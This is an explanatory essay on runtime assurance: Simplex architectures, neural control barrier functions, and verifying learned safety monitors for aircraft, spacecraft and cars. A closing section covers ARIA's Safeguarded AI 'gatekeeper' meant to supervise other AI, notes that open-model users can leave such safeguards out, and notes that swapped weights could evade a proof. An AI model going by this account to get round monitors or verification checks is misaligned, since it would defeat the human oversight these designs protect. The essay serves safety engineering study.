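Engineers often have to build a safe system around a part that nobody can verify, such as a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering with less than 3,000 feet to spare. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this incident to introduce *runtime assurance*, in which a monitor watches an unverified controller and replaces or alters its commands when safety requires it. The safety filter on the braking car is one kind of runtime assurance.

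### The Simplex architecture

Simplex switches between two complete controllers, one simple and trusted, the other complex and unverified. Lui Sha published the principle in 2001 in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, illustrates it with sorting. Suppose an engineer has a verified bubble sort, which is slow, and a fast sorting program that is too complex to verify. The system sets a timer and runs the fast program, allowing it only to rearrange the items. A short routine then checks that the output is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the items instead. The output is always correct, and Sha points out that it would be even if a human did the fast sorting.

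A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can tell whether it is the right one. Simplex only has to check whether the backup controller could recover from the state the command leads to. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the states that the secondary one can stabilise.

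Sha counts the secondary controller as simple because airlines had used its control laws for over 25 years. But he also measures a program's complexity by the number of states that someone still has to check, so a program that has been formally verified and runs unchanged has a *residual* complexity of zero. By this measure, a verified neural barrier is also simple, although it has no service record and nobody can read it.

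The supervising part has to meet a higher standard than the part it supervises. In Sha's account of DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, an autopilot is certified to Level A, the strictest, while the guidance system that steers it is too complex to be certified above Level C. A learned core could fill the guidance system's role, but a learned barrier would fill the autopilot's and so would have to meet Level A. Hobbs and colleagues recommend runtime assurance as a near-term path to certification because the primary controller then doesn't have to meet traditional safety standards, which may not suit it. Part of that advantage is lost if the supervisor contains a neural network, because that network would have to meet those standards.

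Testing alone could not show that a barrier is reliable enough for commercial aviation, which requires protection against any failure more likely than about once in a billion flight hours. To show with 95% confidence that a barrier fails less often than that, an engineer would need about three billion flight hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Assured Autonomy on machines with learned parts. DARPA (2020) said the programme was needed because formal safety assurance for such machines lagged behind the technology. *Assured Autonomy* adds that existing methods assume a system stops learning once it is deployed. A proof about fixed weights relies on the same assumption.

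The programme's goal was *continual assurance*. SRI, one of the funded research groups, defines this in *ALES in Assured Autonomy* as assurance that engineers give provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and evaluate in operation as the system and its surroundings change. According to the *Assured Autonomy Tools Portal*, the programme would produce publicly available tools built into design software, with military autonomous vehicles as the main test problems.

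The definition of continual assurance allows the monitor itself to be learned. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos describes neural network monitors for the same class of machine, calibrated by conformal prediction to detect unusual inputs. Such a monitor is not formally verified, and an input can look familiar just before a crash. A verified neural barrier gives a stronger guarantee if its model of the system is correct.

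### Three arrangements

The cases in earlier sections use learned certificates in three different ways, and retraining has different consequences in each.

For the lidar quadrotor and the docking spacecraft, the proof covers one specific controller. Training produces a controller and a certificate together, and the verifier proves that this controller satisfies the certificate's conditions. Dawson and colleagues describe the certificate as a source of supervision during training that can even replace the usual reward. Because the verifier checks the learned core itself, there is no separate envelope around it. If the engineer retrains the core, the proof no longer applies.

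The neural CBF for the cart-pole is meant to serve as a safety filter for any controller. After training, the verifier proves that at every state in the safe set, some permitted input satisfies the CBF inequality. The proof does not involve the learned core, so verification does not become harder as the core grows more complex. Hobbs and colleagues list this among the main benefits of runtime assurance.

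Henzinger and colleagues' rendezvous monitor starts with a learned barrier that may be wrong and checks it during operation, near the spacecraft's current state. They point out that an incorrect certificate can still be good enough for part of the state space. They prove in advance that the monitor warns in time, under assumptions about its speed and its prediction of reachable states.

| | Proof for one controller | Learned filter | Barrier checked in operation |
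|---|---|---|---|
| What training produces | Controller and certificate | Barrier (the core is separate) | Barrier (the core is separate) |
| What is proved before use | This controller meets the conditions | A safe input exists at every state in the set | The monitor warns in time |
| To prove again if the core changes | Every condition that involves the controller | Nothing | Nothing |
| To prove again if the certificate changes | All conditions | All conditions | Nothing in advance, since the checks run in flight |
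| To prove again if the machine changes | Every condition that involves the dynamics | Every condition that involves the dynamics | That the predictions still cover every reachable state, and that the fail-safe still works |

"Nothing" in the table refers only to safety. A new core still has to be tested to see whether it does its job, and Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the primary controller.

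In the last row, methods that simulate an emergency manoeuvre during operation have an advantage over those that store a barrier. If a car's brakes wear, the engineer changes one number in the simulation, whereas a neural barrier needs retraining and a new proof. Hobbs and colleagues mention this advantage, but warn that longer simulated manoeuvres are more sensitive to noise.

A proof for one controller can also be used to supervise others. In the docking case, the verified controller lowers V from any state outside the goal where V is at or below β, and none of those states is unsafe. The flight computer can therefore let an unverified core choose the thrust, as long as the predicted next state is in the region covered by the proof and has V at or below β. Otherwise the verified controller takes over, which makes this a Simplex design with a learned backup. To guarantee that the spacecraft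 still reaches the goal, the computer must also reject any thrust that does not lower V by at least ε. This method does not work for the lidar quadrotor, because its V depends on the estimation error, which the flight computer does not know.

### The case that the division blurs

The braking car's barrier, d − v²/(2a), is a one-line formula. An engineer can see that it assumes a deceleration of a, predict when the filter will act, and work out what happens if the brakes weaken. The barrier for the cart with a pole is a network with about 4,500 weights, and an engineer can't learn any of this by reading them. The appeal of Simplex was that a person could understand the supervisor, and that is lost when one opaque network supervises another.

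The objection is stronger when the proof is for a single controller, because no separate part is left to understand. The engineer also cannot improve the core without a new proof.

The core and the barrier may also share errors, and the barrier is least useful when they do. If both train in a simulator whose brakes are stronger than the real ones, the core learns to brake late and the barrier allows it.

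### The reply: proved and unproved

A proof about fixed weights does not depend on how anyone found them. Even if someone had found the car's barrier by guessing at random, B′ would still be zero under full braking, and the car would still stop in time. Similarly, the check in Sha's sorting example depends only on the output. On this view, the important division is between what has been proved and what has not, even when the proved part is a neural barrier and the unproved part is a hand-written controller.

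I think this reply answers the objection about opacity as far as safety is concerned.

It also addresses much of the worry about shared mistakes, because the hand-written barrier for the braking car failed too when the brakes were weak. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, Foo similarly summarises Sha's position as the view that reliability depends less on how different the components are than on having one that is simple and reliable.

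However, the reply covers only the properties in the proof. For the car with a = 5, the function d − v² is also a valid CBF. At 10 metres per second it requires a stopping distance of 100 metres, although the car can stop in 10, so the filter would interfere constantly. Anyone who knows the stopping formula can see that the function assumes braking of only 0.5 metres per second squared. If a network had learned the same function, the engineer would have to discover this by testing. Hobbs and colleagues treat avoiding such nuisance interventions as a separate property of a runtime assurance system. Sampling is usually enough to assess it, because a rare unnecessary intervention does much less harm than a rare crash.

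Sha also requires that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, and that the simple part runs on time. A proof about the barrier's weights does not establish either condition. If the core keeps learning in operation, its updates must not be able to change the barrier's weights. The filter must also finish its calculation within each control interval.

### What an engineer can review

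Hobbs and colleagues distinguish *verification*, checking whether engineers built the system correctly, from *validation*, checking whether it was the right system to build. A verifier does only the first, and validation requires someone to read the statement it proved.

That statement can be short even when the barrier is not. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft in formation at the same altitude, which must stay at least 30 metres apart. The state has eight numbers, and a barrier that accounts for speed and turning limits could be a large network, but the safety requirement is one line:

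√((x_L − x_W)² + (y_L − y_W)²) − 30 ≥ 0,

where L marks the leader and W the wingman. An engineer can see at once that the formula leaves out any third aircraft. A barrier verified against it could let the wingman hit one, whether a person or a training program produced the barrier.

Besides the unsafe set, the engineer has to review the dynamics, the input limits and the region that the proof covers, none of which contains the barrier's weights. Earlier sections described two gaps that a reader can also find without looking at the weights. The solver's formula in the 2019 work of Chang and colleagues omitted V(0) = 0, and the formula for the cart-pole had no condition for states that leave through the sides of the box.

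Hand derivation does have one advantage, because someone working through the seven cases that Ames and colleagues derived for cruise control may notice that the model omits reaction delay. A training program returns a barrier without anyone having to think about the cases, so someone has to review the assumptions deliberately.

The reply fails when the statement to be proved contains a learned part that nobody can check by reading, such as the failure classifier and world model in Nakamura and colleagues' work. The division between proved and unproved therefore still holds when the barrier is learned, but it is much less useful when the definition of "unsafe" is learned.

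### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from machines to advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to supply evidence that justifies high confidence that their systems are safe.

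David Dalrymple started a programme with similar aims at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed that humans and frontier AI together build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would make other AI safe to use. This blurs the line between envelope and core more than a neural barrier does, because an AI would also help build the supervisor.

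In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists neural control barrier functions and reach-avoid supermartingales among the acceptable forms of evidence that a system meets its specification. AI finds the certificate, which is the hard part, and a small trusted program checks it. One intended application certifies the combined behaviour of a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, an arrangement close to Simplex. Ammann writes that as proofs scale up, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, so humans need to audit those most carefully. Part of the programme's funding is for tools to help them do this.

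Ammann also claims that neural certificates take far less work to check than to find. The lidar quadrotor doesn't support this, since Yang and colleagues trained its networks in minutes but needed hours to verify them. Even with CT-BaB, verification took more than a quarter of the total time. Checking a neural certificate takes a long search, unlike checking that a list is sorted, which takes one pass. The claim is more plausible if checking a certificate is compared with proving safety directly over whole trajectories, or with finding a certificate by hand.

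A gatekeeper also protects only those who use it. ARIA raised this problem when it changed the programme's direction. The original plan was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI and build agreement that developers should use it, but Ammann writes that timely international consensus has become less likely. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, adds that progress has disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Someone who runs an open model can leave the gatekeeper out.

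ARIA's answer is to protect the systems that such an AI might attack. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. Ammann cites an earlier DARPA programme, HACMS, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The proof then applies to the target, so it holds whether or not the attacker's AI has safeguards.

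The change has moved money away from physical machines, which are the subject of most neural certificates. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use the tools, and moved £18 million of the programme's £59 million budget into developing the tools. It also dropped a planned second call for projects on physical systems, although existing projects will run to completion. In 2026 it committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. The thesis still includes power grids, vehicles and medical devices as later applications, but the programme is due to end in 2027.

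Anyone who relies on such a proof also has to know that it applies to the deployed system. Ammann raises this problem for a regulator who receives a proof from a vendor. Retrained weights for a neural barrier can have the same size and format as the verified weights, so a person could not tell them apart by looking. Storing a cryptographic hash of the verified weights with the proof, and checking the deployed weights against it before each start, would detect a substitution.
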